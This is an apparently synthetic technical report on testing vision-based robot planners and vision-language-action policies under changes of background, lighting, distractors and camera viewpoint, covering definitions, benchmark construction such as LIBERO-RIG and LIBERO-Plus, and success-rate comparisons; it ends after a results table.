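# Testing vision-based planners under changes of background, lighting, distractors and viewpoint

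## What is a vision-based planner, and what counts as a nuisance change?

A vision-based planner is a system that chooses the actions of a machine, such as a robot arm, a car or a wheeled robot, from camera images. Most of these planners learn from recorded examples. Paudel (2022) explains in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* that learning methods assume their training data and the data they meet later come from the same distribution, meaning the same situations in the same proportions. Any departure from this is a distribution shift, and performance tends to fall when one occurs. Paudel separates visual differences between environments from structural ones. For example, a kitchen at dusk differs visually from the same kitchen at noon even if nothing in it has moved, whereas moving the table to another wall makes a structural difference.

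Changes of background, lighting, distractors (objects in view that play no part in the task) and viewpoint are mostly visual differences. To test a planner against them, an experimenter changes how the scene looks, keeps the task the same, and counts how often the planner still succeeds. This requires some agreement on what counts as success and on when a task is still the same task, though the second is harder to settle than it looks.

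### From images to actions

Paudel's survey follows the classical division of a robot system into perception, planning and control. Perception identifies what is around the robot, planning determines how to reach the goal, and control carries out the motions. Many learned systems merge these stages, so in the broad sense a vision-based planner is any system that uses images to choose actions, whether or not it first searches through alternatives.

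A policy maps images, and often a written instruction, directly to actions, without searching. The three policies built for *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) show the usual pattern. At each time step, an image network compresses the camera pictures into a list of numbers, a language network does the same for an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and another network takes in the recent history and outputs a probability distribution over small motions of the robot's hand. The robot samples one motion, makes it, and takes new pictures. The networks were trained by imitation. Human experts steered the simulated arm through each task 50 times with a hand controller, and the networks learned to reproduce the recorded motions from the recorded images. Today's large policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), are general-purpose models of images and text that have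 been trained further on robot data. Many of them predict a sequence of actions at a time. For example, π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that will come up often, predicts ten.

Other planners try actions out before taking any. They do this with a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. The example here is the system that Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built. The user supplies a goal as a picture: this is how the scene should look at the end. A ready-made image network, DINOv2, turns the current picture and the goal picture into grids of features, one vector for each patch of the image. Given the current features and a candidate sequence of actions, the world model predicts the features that would result. The planner scores the candidate by the squared distance between the predicted end and the goal,

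$$C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2,$$

and searches for the sequence with the lowest score. Zhou and colleagues argue for this design on grounds of generality. A policy must already contain the answer to every situation by the time training ends, whereas a planner with a world model can work out a new answer on the spot, provided its predictions hold.

In a policy, a change of appearance alters the input to the single mapping that produces the motion. In a planner like DINO-WM, it alters the starting point of the prediction and may also distort the score. If the table is now red but the goal picture still shows a white one, even a perfect final arrangement will differ from the goal. An experimenter who repaints the table therefore has to decide whether to retake the goal picture too, a decision that isn't needed when the goal is a written instruction.

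These designs overlap. Some recent policies learn to predict future images as well as actions, and a plain imitation policy can attempt the same tasks specified by a goal image as a world-model planner.

### Episodes, success and two test beds

An episode is one attempt at a task, running from a starting state until the planner passes a success test or runs out of time. The success test is a yes-or-no rule fixed in advance, and the success rate is the share of episodes that pass. Much of the evidence on changed appearances comes from two simulated test beds, which apply this scheme differently.

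LIBERO is a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. Liu and colleagues designed the original 130 tasks to study how a robot can keep learning new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones. Current work mostly uses 40 of them, in four suites of ten. In every Spatial task, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, and only location distinguishes the correct bowl from an identical one. Each Object task has a different object to pick up and place. The Goal suite keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and varies what the robot must do with them, such as opening a drawer and putting the bowl inside. Tasks in the Long suite require multiple steps, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. An episode ends in success when the simulator's state meets all of the task's logical conditions, such as On(A, B) or Open(X).

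Push-T is much simpler. A round pusher slides on a flat canvas and must push a T-shaped block to a target pose (position and angle). An action is a two-dimensional displacement of the point the pusher heads for. There is no gripper, no instruction and no third dimension, but the task is harder than it sounds because the block turns as the pusher slides it. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes Push-T as a standard test bed for world models. In its protocol, the start and the goal come from one recorded trajectory, 25 time steps apart, and the planner has 50 steps to reach the goal. The recording shows that the goal is reachable, so a failure cannot be due to an impossible task.

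Even a task as simple as Push-T can have more than one success test, and success rates are comparable only if they use the same one. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) uses two. The first requires only that the block end within 20 units and 20 degrees of its goal pose, on a canvas 512 units wide. The second, the official criterion, limits the joint position error of the block and pusher to 20 units, so the pusher must also finish near its own target. A planner that places the block correctly but then moves the pusher too far from its target passes the first test but fails the second.

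Averaging needs a convention too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark that adds changed conditions to LIBERO, averages in two steps. If a planner succeeds in $k_i$ of its $n_i$ episodes on task $i$, and the changed condition applies to $M$ tasks, then

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{k_1}{n_1} + \frac{k_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{k_M}{n_M}\right).$$

Each fraction is the share of successful episodes on one task. The success rate is the unweighted average of these fractions, so each task counts equally, however many episodes it has. Episodes that run out of time count as failures.

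### The nominal condition

The effect of a change is measured against the nominal condition, the unchanged setting, which is close to the one in which the planner trained. On LIBERO, nominal performance is near its ceiling. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* measured 17 policies on eight of the 40 tasks, two from each suite. Twelve policies succeeded in more than 90% of nominal episodes, and the best reached 98.5%. This makes LIBERO a convenient test bed, because when a policy nearly always succeeds, its success rate can drop a long way and task difficulty explains little of any drop.

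A nominal condition includes where things begin and where they must end up, as well as how they look. On Push-T, with starts and goals taken from expert demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues reported 90% success for DINO-WM over 50 pairs of starts and goals. Maes and colleagues, also using expert demonstrations, obtained 92% for DINO-WM and 94% for a newer world model, LeWM, over 50 episodes. When they instead took starts and goals from trajectories of random actions, keeping every colour and shape the same, DINO-WM fell to 20.0% and LeWM to 50.8%. Anyone measuring how much a repainted canvas lowers success therefore has to use a baseline with the same kind of starts and goals, because DINO-WM's baseline is 92% with one kind and 20% with the other.

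A high nominal success rate is also weaker evidence of competence than it may seem. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes strong policies that repeated the original grasping motion after the target object had been removed, and that headed for the object's usual place after it had been moved. The paper notes that this does not prove memorisation, but it matters for tests of appearance. A policy that ignored its cameras and replayed one fixed motion would look perfectly robust to changes of colour or light, as long as the objects stayed in place. Robustness to appearance is therefore useful only in a planner that does respond when the scene changes in ways that affect the task.

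### A definition

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, offer a way to say which changes matter. Their taxonomy, STAR-Gen, describes a task by three things: a distribution over starting states, an instruction, and a success function that maps what happened in an episode to 0 or 1. The starting states, passed through the camera, give a distribution of initial images $p(o_0)$. Gao and colleagues also assume an expert policy, one that produces successful episodes of the task. A perturbation turns a task $\tau$ into a new task $\tau'$, and they classify it by what it affects:

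- it is visual if the distribution of initial images changes, $p_\tau(o_0) \neq p_{\tau'}(o_0)$;
- it is semantic if the instruction changes;
- it is behavioural if the expert must change its distribution of actions.

A perturbation can belong to more than one of these categories. Moving a carrot to a new spot on the table is both visual and behavioural, while making it heavier without changing its appearance is behavioural but not visual. A nuisance change is visual but not behavioural and leaves the instruction unchanged, so the images differ but the correct actions stay the same.

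Because the expert takes images as input, "the same behaviour" is best judged by whether the expert makes the same motions when the same objects are in the same places. In a simulator, one can check this by recording a successful sequence of actions in the nominal scene, applying the change, and replaying the sequence without using camera images. If the replay fails, the change has altered what the robot must do. A successful replay is less conclusive because it needs no cameras, which matters in the dim-light case below.

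The condition on images covers only the start of an episode. A lamp that goes out halfway through does not affect $p(o_0)$, but it is clearly the same kind of change. The natural fix is to compare images over the whole episode.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction between visual and behavioural changes reflects a real difference in how planners respond. Gao and colleagues tested VLAs on a real robot arm with four base tasks and 55 perturbations of them. Across models, the average correlation between success rates on two purely visual types of change was 0.84, while the average for two types from different categories was 0.02. These numbers are rough because the study had so few models and only five trials per condition, but the difference between them is large.

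### Hard cases

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* contains several changes that are very similar except that some count as nuisance changes and others don't. The table gives success rates on the Goal suite for three VLAs, each with a nominal success rate above 93% over the four suites combined.

| Change | Must the expert's actions change? | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant clutter | No | 91.7% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
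| Object restricting the arm's path | Yes | 0.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| New texture on the work surface | No | 88.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Raised support or receiving object | Yes | 0.0% | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| Moved camera | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Whether a distractor counts as a nuisance change depends on where it stands relative to the arm's motion. A box beside the plate is a nuisance, but if the same box is between the bowl and the plate, the arm has to go round it. The change is then behavioural, although the box still has nothing to do with the task. Gao and colleagues accordingly list the placement of distractors under visual changes, and clutter that affects behaviour under a mixed heading. The policies in the table coped with clutter but failed almost completely when an obstacle restricted their path, even though the benchmark's designers made sure that a collision-free route remained.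 Further training on demonstrations with changes of this kind raised π0.5's score on path obstacles from 19.8% to 96.3%, in tasks outside that training. This suggests that it had failed earlier because it had not learned to go round obstacles.

**Raising the table** is a behavioural change, because the gripper must stop higher and the old motion would drive it into the table. In a photograph, it may be hard to tell from a change of background. A new texture on a table of the same height is a nuisance change, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* keeps it one by holding the table's geometry, its friction and the positions of the objects fixed. The penalty for raising the table varies a good deal with the task. On the Long suite, MolmoAct2 scored 83.3% both with the raised table and with the new texture.

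Moderate dimming is a standard example of a nuisance change, but dimming stops being one when the images no longer show where the bowl is. Such severe dimming would still pass the replay check, because the bowl has not moved and a blind replay of the old motion would succeed. Under the definition, however, it is not a nuisance change. The definition's expert works from images, and if it cannot reliably locate the bowl in them, its best available behaviour changes to something else, such as feeling about, waiting or stopping.

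Whether a change counts as a nuisance depends on the robot's sensors. An object that blocks one camera may be only a nuisance if the robot has a second view, but may hide information the task requires if it doesn't. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a test in which an object hides much of the target from the fixed scene camera. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 55.0% of these episodes on the Goal suite and 41.7% on the Long suite. A variant without the hand-mounted wrist camera scored 0.0% on both.

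Whether moving the camera is a nuisance change depends on the frame in which the planner expresses its actions, so a viewpoint test means little unless that frame is known. If the planner commands its arm in coordinates fixed to the robot's base, such as ten centimetres to the robot's left, moving the camera changes every picture but none of the correct commands. This is a nuisance change, and Gao and colleagues class camera pose as purely visual. But if the planner expresses its actions in the camera's frame, the correct commands can change too. Suppose the command is ten centimetres to the right of the image. After an overhead camera turns by 10 degrees about its line of sight, the same physical motion becomes about 9.8 centimetres along the image's horizontal axis and 1.7 along its vertical one. The expert has to output different numbers, so the change is behavioural by definition, even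 though nothing on the table has moved and the hand follows the same path.

Whether a change counts as a nuisance depends on what it demands of an expert, not on how hard it is for a particular planner. In the camera row of the table, all three policies failed nearly every episode, even though the camera move required no new motion. The extra training that nearly solved the path obstacles raised π0.5's success rate on camera changes only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

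*LIBERO-Pro2.0* requires its changes to preserve the task's goal and success test, but not the behaviour needed to succeed, so it allows moved targets, blocked paths and swapped objects. Of its 22 changes that are in place from the start of an episode, at most nine count as nuisance changes by the definition above. Its overall averages therefore mix the effects of changing how the scene looks with those of changing what the robot must do.

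### Adversarial inputs

A sticker or faint pattern of pixel noise designed to make a planner fail also meets the formal definition of a nuisance change, because it changes the images but not the correct actions. It differs from an ordinary nuisance change in how it is chosen. An attacker searches over possible changes, usually by trying them on the planner, and keeps the one that does the most damage. Someone testing nuisance changes sets the conditions without regard to the planner's mistakes, for instance by drawing lamp positions at random from a range or by turning the camera through set angles.

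A nuisance test estimates the average of $SR(\eta)$, the success rate under a change with details $\eta$, over a stated mix of conditions, while an attack looks for its minimum. A planner can succeed under 95% of lamp positions and still always fail at one position that random testing will seldom find and an attack is designed to find. Searching ordinary, physically plausible lighting for the worst case falls between the two, because the changes are natural but the selection is adversarial. The resulting success rate is a useful warning, but it does not estimate the planner's average performance under ordinary conditions.

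## Which classes of change are tested, and how is a test condition built?

A planner's average performance depends on the mix of test conditions, so experimenters first divide the possible changes into classes. This also helps them trace the cause of a drop in performance. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that does worse at a new kitchen counter, perhaps because of the counter's appearance or its height. If these are separate classes, an experimenter can change one while keeping the other fixed.

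### Four lists of classes

Researchers have not agreed on which changes to test. Xie and colleagues studied seven factors: background, lighting, distractors, table texture, object texture, table position and camera position. Their simulated test bed, Factor World, can vary eleven. They left out the size and shape of objects because an expert program that can handle any object is harder to write. They also left out the arm's starting pose because a robot's operator can usually control it. They varied the remaining factor, the objects' starting positions, in every episode.

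Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, use 14 axes in four groups. Three axes change the colour, texture and size of the object that the robot handles, and three do the same for the object that receives it, such as the rack for a wine bottle. Six belong to a "background" group, and two change friction and mass. Pumacay and colleagues describe all of them as covariate shifts, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the right action for a given input stays the same:

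$$p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x).$$

That fits a new wall texture well, but not extra mass, which can change the right action without changing the image.

This report bases its definition of a nuisance change on STAR-Gen, a taxonomy with three levels. A factor is one kind of change, such as lighting. An axis groups similar factors, and a category groups all the axes that affect the same combination of images, instruction and behaviour. There are seven possible combinations, and Gao and colleagues divide 22 axes among them. They argue that the categories are complete, but they drew the axes from existing research and expect others to add more.

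*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the 40 LIBERO tasks along seven dimensions: object layout, background textures, lighting, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting joint angles, the wording of the instruction, and image noise such as blur and fog.

| List | Background | Lighting | Distractors | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: 7 factors | Own factor; table texture is another | Own factor | Own factor | Own factor (camera position) |
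| Pumacay and colleagues: 14 axes | Wall texture, table colour and table texture, three axes of the "background" group | Light colour, in the "background" group | Own axis, in the "background" group | Camera pose, in the "background" group |
| STAR-Gen: 22 axes | "Visual scene" axis | "Image augmentations" axis, with blur and contrast | "Visual scene" axis; clutter that changes behaviour has another | "Viewpoint" axis, with partial occlusion |
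| LIBERO-Plus: 7 dimensions | Own dimension, covering both the room and the work surface | Own dimension: colour, direction, highlights, shadows | "Objects layout", with moves of the target object | Own dimension: distance, position, orientation |

The meaning of "background" varies most between papers. Xie and colleagues covered either the wall behind a real robot's workspace or the work surface with the same patterned paper. They counted these as two factors, and performance fell far more when the paper was on the work surface. A single background score, like the one in LIBERO-Plus, combines the two. For Pumacay and colleagues, the background includes the lamps and the cameras. In *ROBOSNAP*, a method for rebuilding real scenes in simulation from one photograph, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) use "background" for a test that adds cubes and fruit to the table, which would usually be called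 distractors.

The distractor classes differ too. LIBERO-Plus adds objects from a set of 416 unseen by the policies, but reports them together with changes to the target object's position, which require new motions. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses distractors as obstacles. It places them inside the volume the arm passed through in a successful demonstration, and 70% of them are tall, which makes them behavioural changes.

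The lists also define lighting differently. Pumacay and colleagues change the colour of three lamps, and Xie and colleagues change brightness in simulation. LIBERO-Plus can also move the light source and switch shadows off. STAR-Gen groups lighting with blur and contrast as changes that a simple image transform can imitate. This grouping is reasonable for a slightly dimmer room, but not for a lamp moved to the other side of the table, because that moves every shadow.

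Viewpoint tests differ mostly in how far they move the camera. Pumacay and colleagues turn each camera by at most 0.05 about each axis, which is about 3 degrees if the unit is radians. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A policy could easily pass one test and fail the other, and both results would be reported under "camera". It also matters whether the planner is given the camera's new position. In their real-robot tests, Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated the camera each time they moved it. The policy they tested, PerAct, combines colour and depth images into a three-dimensional grid before choosing an action, so with a correct calibration the objects stay roughly where they were in the grid. The planner would not get this correction if someone bumped the camera.

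### Building one condition

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents in unusual detail how its test conditions are built. The benchmark keeps LIBERO's tasks and changes the robot's hardware and setup. Four of its eleven classes of change concern cameras: the orientation, position and field of view of the scene camera, and the mounting of the wrist camera. The others include table height and the rate at which the controller runs. Suppose the condition to be built is a scene camera turned by 10 degrees.

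LIBERO-RIG tests changes in camera orientation and position separately. In the orientation class, the camera turns on its mount but stays where it is. In the position class, it moves to another point on a sphere around the workspace and turns to face the centre again. Knocking a real camera would probably change both, but a test that combined them could not show which change the policy failed to handle.

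Next comes the severity scale. For orientation, Cui and colleagues use $v$ = 2, 5, 10, 15 and 25 degrees. They split each turn equally between pitch (up and down), yaw (left and right) and roll (about the line of sight):

$$\text{pitch} = \pm\frac{v}{\sqrt3}, \qquad \text{yaw} = \pm\frac{v}{\sqrt3}, \qquad \text{roll} = \pm\frac{v}{\sqrt3}.$$

For small angles, the total turn is approximately the square root of the sum of the squares of its three parts, $\sqrt{3\,(v/\sqrt3)^2} = v$. Even at 25 degrees, the true angle is within a few per cent of $v$. At level 3, where $v$ is 10 degrees, each part is about 5.8 degrees. The signs of the three parts vary between episodes, which gives eight directions of turn, but the size of the turn is fixed within a condition. If size also varied, a success rate of 60% could mean either that the policy has difficulty with every 10-degree turn or that it succeeds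 on small turns and fails on large ones.

The scale starts low so that it brackets the point where success begins to fall. If every policy failed at the lowest level, the test would show only that the threshold lies somewhere below it. Cui and colleagues do not claim that their low levels match how far cameras drift in real use, which would have to be measured on real cameras. The levels have no common unit across classes. Level 3 is a 10-degree turn for orientation, but for position it is a 20-degree move round the sphere with the camera 1.2 times farther away or closer. When a change in position lowers success more than a change in orientation at level 3, part of the reason may be how the designers set that level for each class.

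LIBERO-Plus sets its difficulty levels by running four policies on every altered task. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four solved, and level 5 contains those that none solved. Unlike physical units, these levels can be compared across classes of change, but they do not show how far a camera moved. The four policies also score 100% at level 1 and 0% at level 5 by construction. The levels measure difficulty for one set of policies from one period, so a later policy with different weaknesses could solve some level 5 tasks easily.

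The experimenter then fixes all random choices before any policy runs. LIBERO-RIG stores them in files with checksums, which reveal any later edit. The files have 107,000 entries, one for each episode that a policy must complete. Each episode therefore applies the same turn, in the same direction, to every policy, and nobody can redraw a condition after seeing an unfavourable result. If the planner's training also included varied scenes, the test needs separate material. Xie and colleagues divided 162 textures evenly between training and testing, and set aside 70 of their 170 distractor objects for testing.

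A test condition must keep the original starting states and success test. LIBERO supplies 50 fixed starting states for each task, so a condition covering one suite of ten tasks has 500 episodes, each matching a nominal episode with the objects in the same places. Pumacay and colleagues ran 25 episodes per task and condition and let object positions vary between episodes. With so few episodes, a condition can look harmful partly because the objects happened to be in awkward places. In LIBERO-RIG the policy also receives no information about the change, so it processes images from a turned camera as it would those from any other camera.

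### The nominal control

The nominal run provides the baseline and also checks that the test software works. Before admitting a policy to LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues ran it for up to 400 nominal episodes and compared the result with the success rate its developers had published. This exposed an error in their set-up for X-VLA, a policy that outputs target positions for the hand. Their software had converted these positions into small displacements, which reduced nominal success to between 1% and 57%, depending on the suite. When they restored the native format, it rose to 97.6%. If they had run only the altered conditions, they might have reported that X-VLA could not handle turned cameras at all.

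The planner's training data has to include the baseline scene. Gao and colleagues point out that some evaluations recreate a scene from another group's training data, and that an imperfect copy introduces unintended changes. For their real-robot tests, they recorded 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each base task in the evaluation scene and included them in training, so a new sink colour was a change from what the policy had been trained on in that scene.

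An unchanged success rate can also mean that the altered input never reached the policy. The policy NORA has no wrist-camera input, and each episode had the same outcome at all five levels of wrist-camera change. This is not evidence of robustness, but these conditions are useful for checking the software because their outcomes should also match the nominal run exactly. In fact, 30 of 2,000 episodes differed from the nominal run, for a net gain of four successes. Cui and colleagues could not isolate the cause, which may lie in the code that applies changes or in small numerical differences between runs. They declined to interpret any effect of that size.

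### Checking that a failure is the planner's

A turned camera may point past the bowl, which a blind replay cannot detect. Cui and colleagues therefore audited visibility separately.

The simulator replayed one human demonstration of each task under every altered camera direction. At every tenth frame, it labelled each pixel with the object it belonged to, and an object counted as visible if it covered at least 15 pixels. A combination of task, condition and direction counted as blind if any object essential to the goal was visible in fewer than 5% of these frames. Any threshold from 3% to 10% would have changed at most six of the 315 blind combinations, because objects tended to be in view either most of the time or never.

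These combinations account for 2,017 of the 40,000 episodes in the four camera classes, or 5.0%. None involved an altered wrist camera, so they make up 6.7% of the episodes with an altered scene camera. They are concentrated in the top three severity levels for camera position and the top level for orientation. The object most often missing was the basket that all tasks in the Object suite share.

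The audit shows that some very low scores were not caused by a hidden goal object. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of episodes on the Goal suite at level 4 of camera position, and none of those episodes was blind. The audit is less informative about successes. A policy that succeeds when the goal object is hidden from the scene camera may have memorised where the object usually stands or found it with the wrist camera. Cui and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim of memorisation for this reason.

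Passing the audit shows that an object is in the picture, but an object that covers only 15 pixels may be too small to recognise. The audit also would not work for lighting changes, which LIBERO-RIG does not include. The simulator labels pixels by object regardless of brightness, so a bowl in complete darkness would count as fully visible. A lighting test needs a check on the images that the policy receives, such as asking people to point to the bowl.

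Some changes raise the opposite problem: the goal is in plain view, but the robot may no longer be able to reach it. In one LIBERO-RIG class, every commanded motion comes out rotated about the vertical by up to 25 degrees, as it might after a faulty calibration between camera and arm. This is not a nuisance change, because the correct commands differ, but it allows an elegant check. If the fault turns a command $a$ into $R(v)\,a$, where $R(v)$ is a rotation by $v$, then a controller that knows $v$ can send

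$$a_{\text{comp}} = R(-v)\,a_{\text{demo}},$$

and the arm will carry out the original demonstration. Compensated replays of this kind, together with similar ones for commands that come out too strong or too weak, succeeded at 93% to 107% of the rate for ordinary replays. Figures above 100% are chance. With 20 replays per suite, a single replay moves the rate by 5 percentage points. The comparison has to be with ordinary replays because even these succeed only 70% to 90% of the time in an unaltered scene.

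When the robot's base has moved or the table is higher, no fixed correction to each command restores the old motion. For these changes and for altered control rates, Cui and colleagues wrote a controller that follows a demonstration's path while repeatedly reading the arm's true position. They required it to reach 80% of its own nominal success rate. It fell short in 30 of the 80 cases they checked, which suggested that those 30 were unfair.

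All 30 rejections turned out to be the controller's errors. In 29 of them, at least one tested policy had reached 30% or more of its nominal success rate on the same episodes, and in 17 a policy had succeeded more than 85% of the time. In the remaining case, four policies had succeeded 20 times between them. Most of the rejections came from the Goal suite. Even at that suite's mildest level, the controller succeeded only 58% to 68% of the time, while every policy scored at least 91%. Such a check can prove that a task is possible, but a failure may reflect only the limits of the checking program.

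Cui and colleagues originally excluded the conditions that failed the check. This raised the average scores of four policies by between 0.007 and 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the largest gains for the less robust ones, and reversed the order of π0 and π0.5 on table height. The rejected conditions were harder but still possible, which made them some of the best for telling policies apart. In the final benchmark, they count all 210 conditions and publish the results of the checks beside the scores. They also count and list the blind episodes, although the case for excluding these is stronger, since a policy with only a scene camera has no fair chance when the goal is out of view. The published list at least lets anyone recompute the score without them.

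LIBERO-Plus filters in the other direction, by removing easy tasks. It generated 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or most of its baseline policies solved, and balanced the remainder to leave 10,030. The filtered set separates good policies from better ones more sharply, but a success rate on it underestimates how often a policy would succeed on changes drawn at random from the same ranges.

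### Ways of producing the change

In a simulator, the experimenter edits the scene description and renders it again. All cameras then show the same three-dimensional scene, so a new tabletop has the same grain in the wrist camera as in the scene camera, and shadows fall where the simulated lamp puts them. The drawback is limited realism. In LIBERO-Plus, shadows are either on or off, and Factor World sets lighting with two brightness values between 0.2 and 0.8. So few settings make it difficult to represent light that bounces off a coloured wall or a camera that adjusts its own exposure.

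Pumacay and colleagues tested how well their simulated changes stand in for real ones. They trained one copy of PerAct in simulation and another on a real robot, then compared their success rates on four tasks under matching changes. The squared correlation $R^2$ was between 0.74 and 0.94 for wall texture, distractors, table colour and light colour, but only between 0.46 and 0.52 for table texture and camera pose. Even the higher values need some caution, because each point in the comparison is one run of one task, and a task that is hard both in simulation and on the real robot produces correlation even if the simulated change doesn't resemble the real one.

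Altering the pixels takes much less work than changing the lights, and it can also be done on a real robot. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests robustness to light by halving the red, green and blue values of every camera image before the policy receives it. The change is exactly repeatable. But the scene's lighting does not change, so every shadow and reflection stays in place at half its brightness. A dark room also gives noisier images, and the camera may lengthen its exposure and blur the moving arm. Halving the pixel values reproduces none of these effects, so passing the test shows only that a policy tolerates lower pixel values.

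RoboPRO simulates a vibrating camera by shifting each image by up to five pixels in a random direction. Shifting the whole image uniformly roughly reproduces small changes in the camera's angle, but not side-to-side movement, which would shift nearby objects more than distant ones. RoboPRO draws a new shift for every frame, whereas it sets the lighting once at the start of an episode.

A generative image model can make changes that are hard to program, such as replacing an office with a kitchen, but keeping those changes consistent is difficult. The planner's actions determine what the cameras see next, so the model would have to edit every new frame from every camera while the robot is working. If it edits each picture separately, nothing guarantees that a new tabletop will look the same from the wrist camera as from one across the room, or that the arm's shadow on it will be consistent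 with the lamp.

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this in ROBOSNAP by using the image model only once per scene. It removes the table and objects from a single photograph and fills in the room behind them, with instructions to preserve the lighting and the camera's perspective. A second model turns the finished picture into a three-dimensional background, which any number of cameras can view consistently. The simulator renders the table, objects and robot separately, and the software combines the two images pixel by pixel:

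$$I_{\text{out}} = m\,I_{\text{fg}} + (1-m)\,I_{\text{bg}},$$

where $m$ is 1 if the foreground is nearer at that pixel and 0 otherwise. Cameras now agree, but shadows remain a weak point. Wherever $m$ is 0, the output is the background exactly as it was, so nothing in this formula lets the arm darken the wall behind it. Success rates for one policy in the rebuilt scenes followed its real success rates closely across ten tasks, with a correlation of 0.887. Those were unaltered scenes, however, and the result does not establish that a simulated change of light has the same effect as a real one.

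Physically changing the room produces correct shadows, reflections and exposure automatically, but changing only one thing is much harder. A tablecloth changes the table's friction as well as its colour, and a room with its lamps off still has daylight from the window, which varies through the day. Putting objects back in the same place is also difficult, and Pumacay and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their real-robot tests.

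### A protocol on a real robot

ROBOSNAP tests robustness with a careful physical protocol. Zhang and colleagues used a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper on ten tasks, including putting a spoon in a pot and closing a laptop. Before each trial, they returned the objects to prescribed positions. The policy then had at most 2,000 steps, or 5,000 for a long microwave task that they scored as two stages. They counted a trial as a success only if the robot reached the state described in the instruction and that state was still stable at the end. They counted partial completion as a failure, along with any trial they had to stop because of unsafe motion, a severe collision or an invalid robot state. Discarding the stopped trials instead would raise the score of a policy that becomes dangerous when the scene changes.

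They ran 30 trials of each task in the original setting, in three batches of ten, and then made six changes one at a time:

- they moved the object to be handled about 10 centimetres in a fixed direction;
- they put cubes and fruit on the table;
- they turned off the room light;
- they covered the table with a cloth, the same one in every trial;
- they moved the camera to another fixed viewpoint;
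- they started the arm from a different pose.

The first and last are behavioural changes. The other four correspond to distractors, lighting, background and viewpoint, as long as the cubes and fruit don't obstruct the arm. With ten tasks, seven settings and 30 trials per task in each setting, testing one policy takes 2,100 trials, and someone has to reset the table before each trial.

This expense explains why each class has only one setting. Thirty trials with one tablecloth give a fair idea of how the policy performs with that tablecloth, but the result might have been different with a striped one. Xie and colleagues instead tested several settings per class on their mobile robot. They used two lighting conditions, made with bright LED lamps and coloured filters, and three sets of distractors. They also used three patterns of paper on the work surface, three on the wall behind it, and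 two new viewpoints, obtained by turning the robot's head, which holds the cameras. Each test consisted of only 12 trials, two for each of six objects to pick up.

Zhang and colleagues restored the same starting arrangement of objects each time, which makes a drop in success easier to attribute to the change, but their result covers few arrangements. Xie and colleagues shuffled the target and the distractors between trials. Their results cover more of the situations a robot would meet, but some of the difference between two settings may come from easier or harder arrangements. Pumacay and colleagues 3D-printed the task objects, with two alternative colours, textures and sizes, and released the files so that other laboratories could repeat the physical tests more easily.

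## How much does each class of change cost robot policies?

Among the large policies of 2026, moving the scene camera usually lowers success the most of the four classes of change, and new lighting lowers it the least. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six such policies on altered LIBERO tasks. Average success was 58.3% with a changed scene camera and 95.4% under changed lighting. The ranking was different for smaller policies from a few years earlier. Even now, two tests of the same policy can differ by tens of percentage points on the same class of change, so a figure means little without details of how the test was designed.

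### Early results

Xie and colleagues compared these classes of change in 2023, using policies trained by imitation learning in simulation and on a mobile robot. New backgrounds were among the easiest changes for the policies to handle, and new camera positions and table textures were among the hardest. The order of difficulty was similar in both settings, though each test on the real robot had only 12 trials.

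A year later, Pumacay and colleagues found a different order of severity. They tested five policies on 20 simulated tasks, with 25 episodes per task and condition, and success fell by 30% to 50% across the classes of change. Changes to distractors, the target object's colour and lighting reduced success the most. Changes to viewpoint reduced it less, but they turned the cameras by only about 3 degrees.

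### Ten policies on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* gives a broader comparison, testing ten policies on 2,000 altered tasks per class of change, 500 for each of the four LIBERO suites. The table shows six of the ten. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that outputs actions as compressed tokens. WorldVLA learns to predict the next camera image as well as the next actions.

| Policy | Cameras | Nominal | Viewpoint | Lighting | Background | Distractors or moved target |
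|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Scene and wrist | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | Scene | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| π0 | Scene and wrist | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | Scene and wrist | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| NORA | Scene | 87.9% | 4.0% | 31.0% | 50.5% | 63.9% |
| WorldVLA | Scene | 79.1% | 0.3% | 29.4% | 14.5% | 39.4% |

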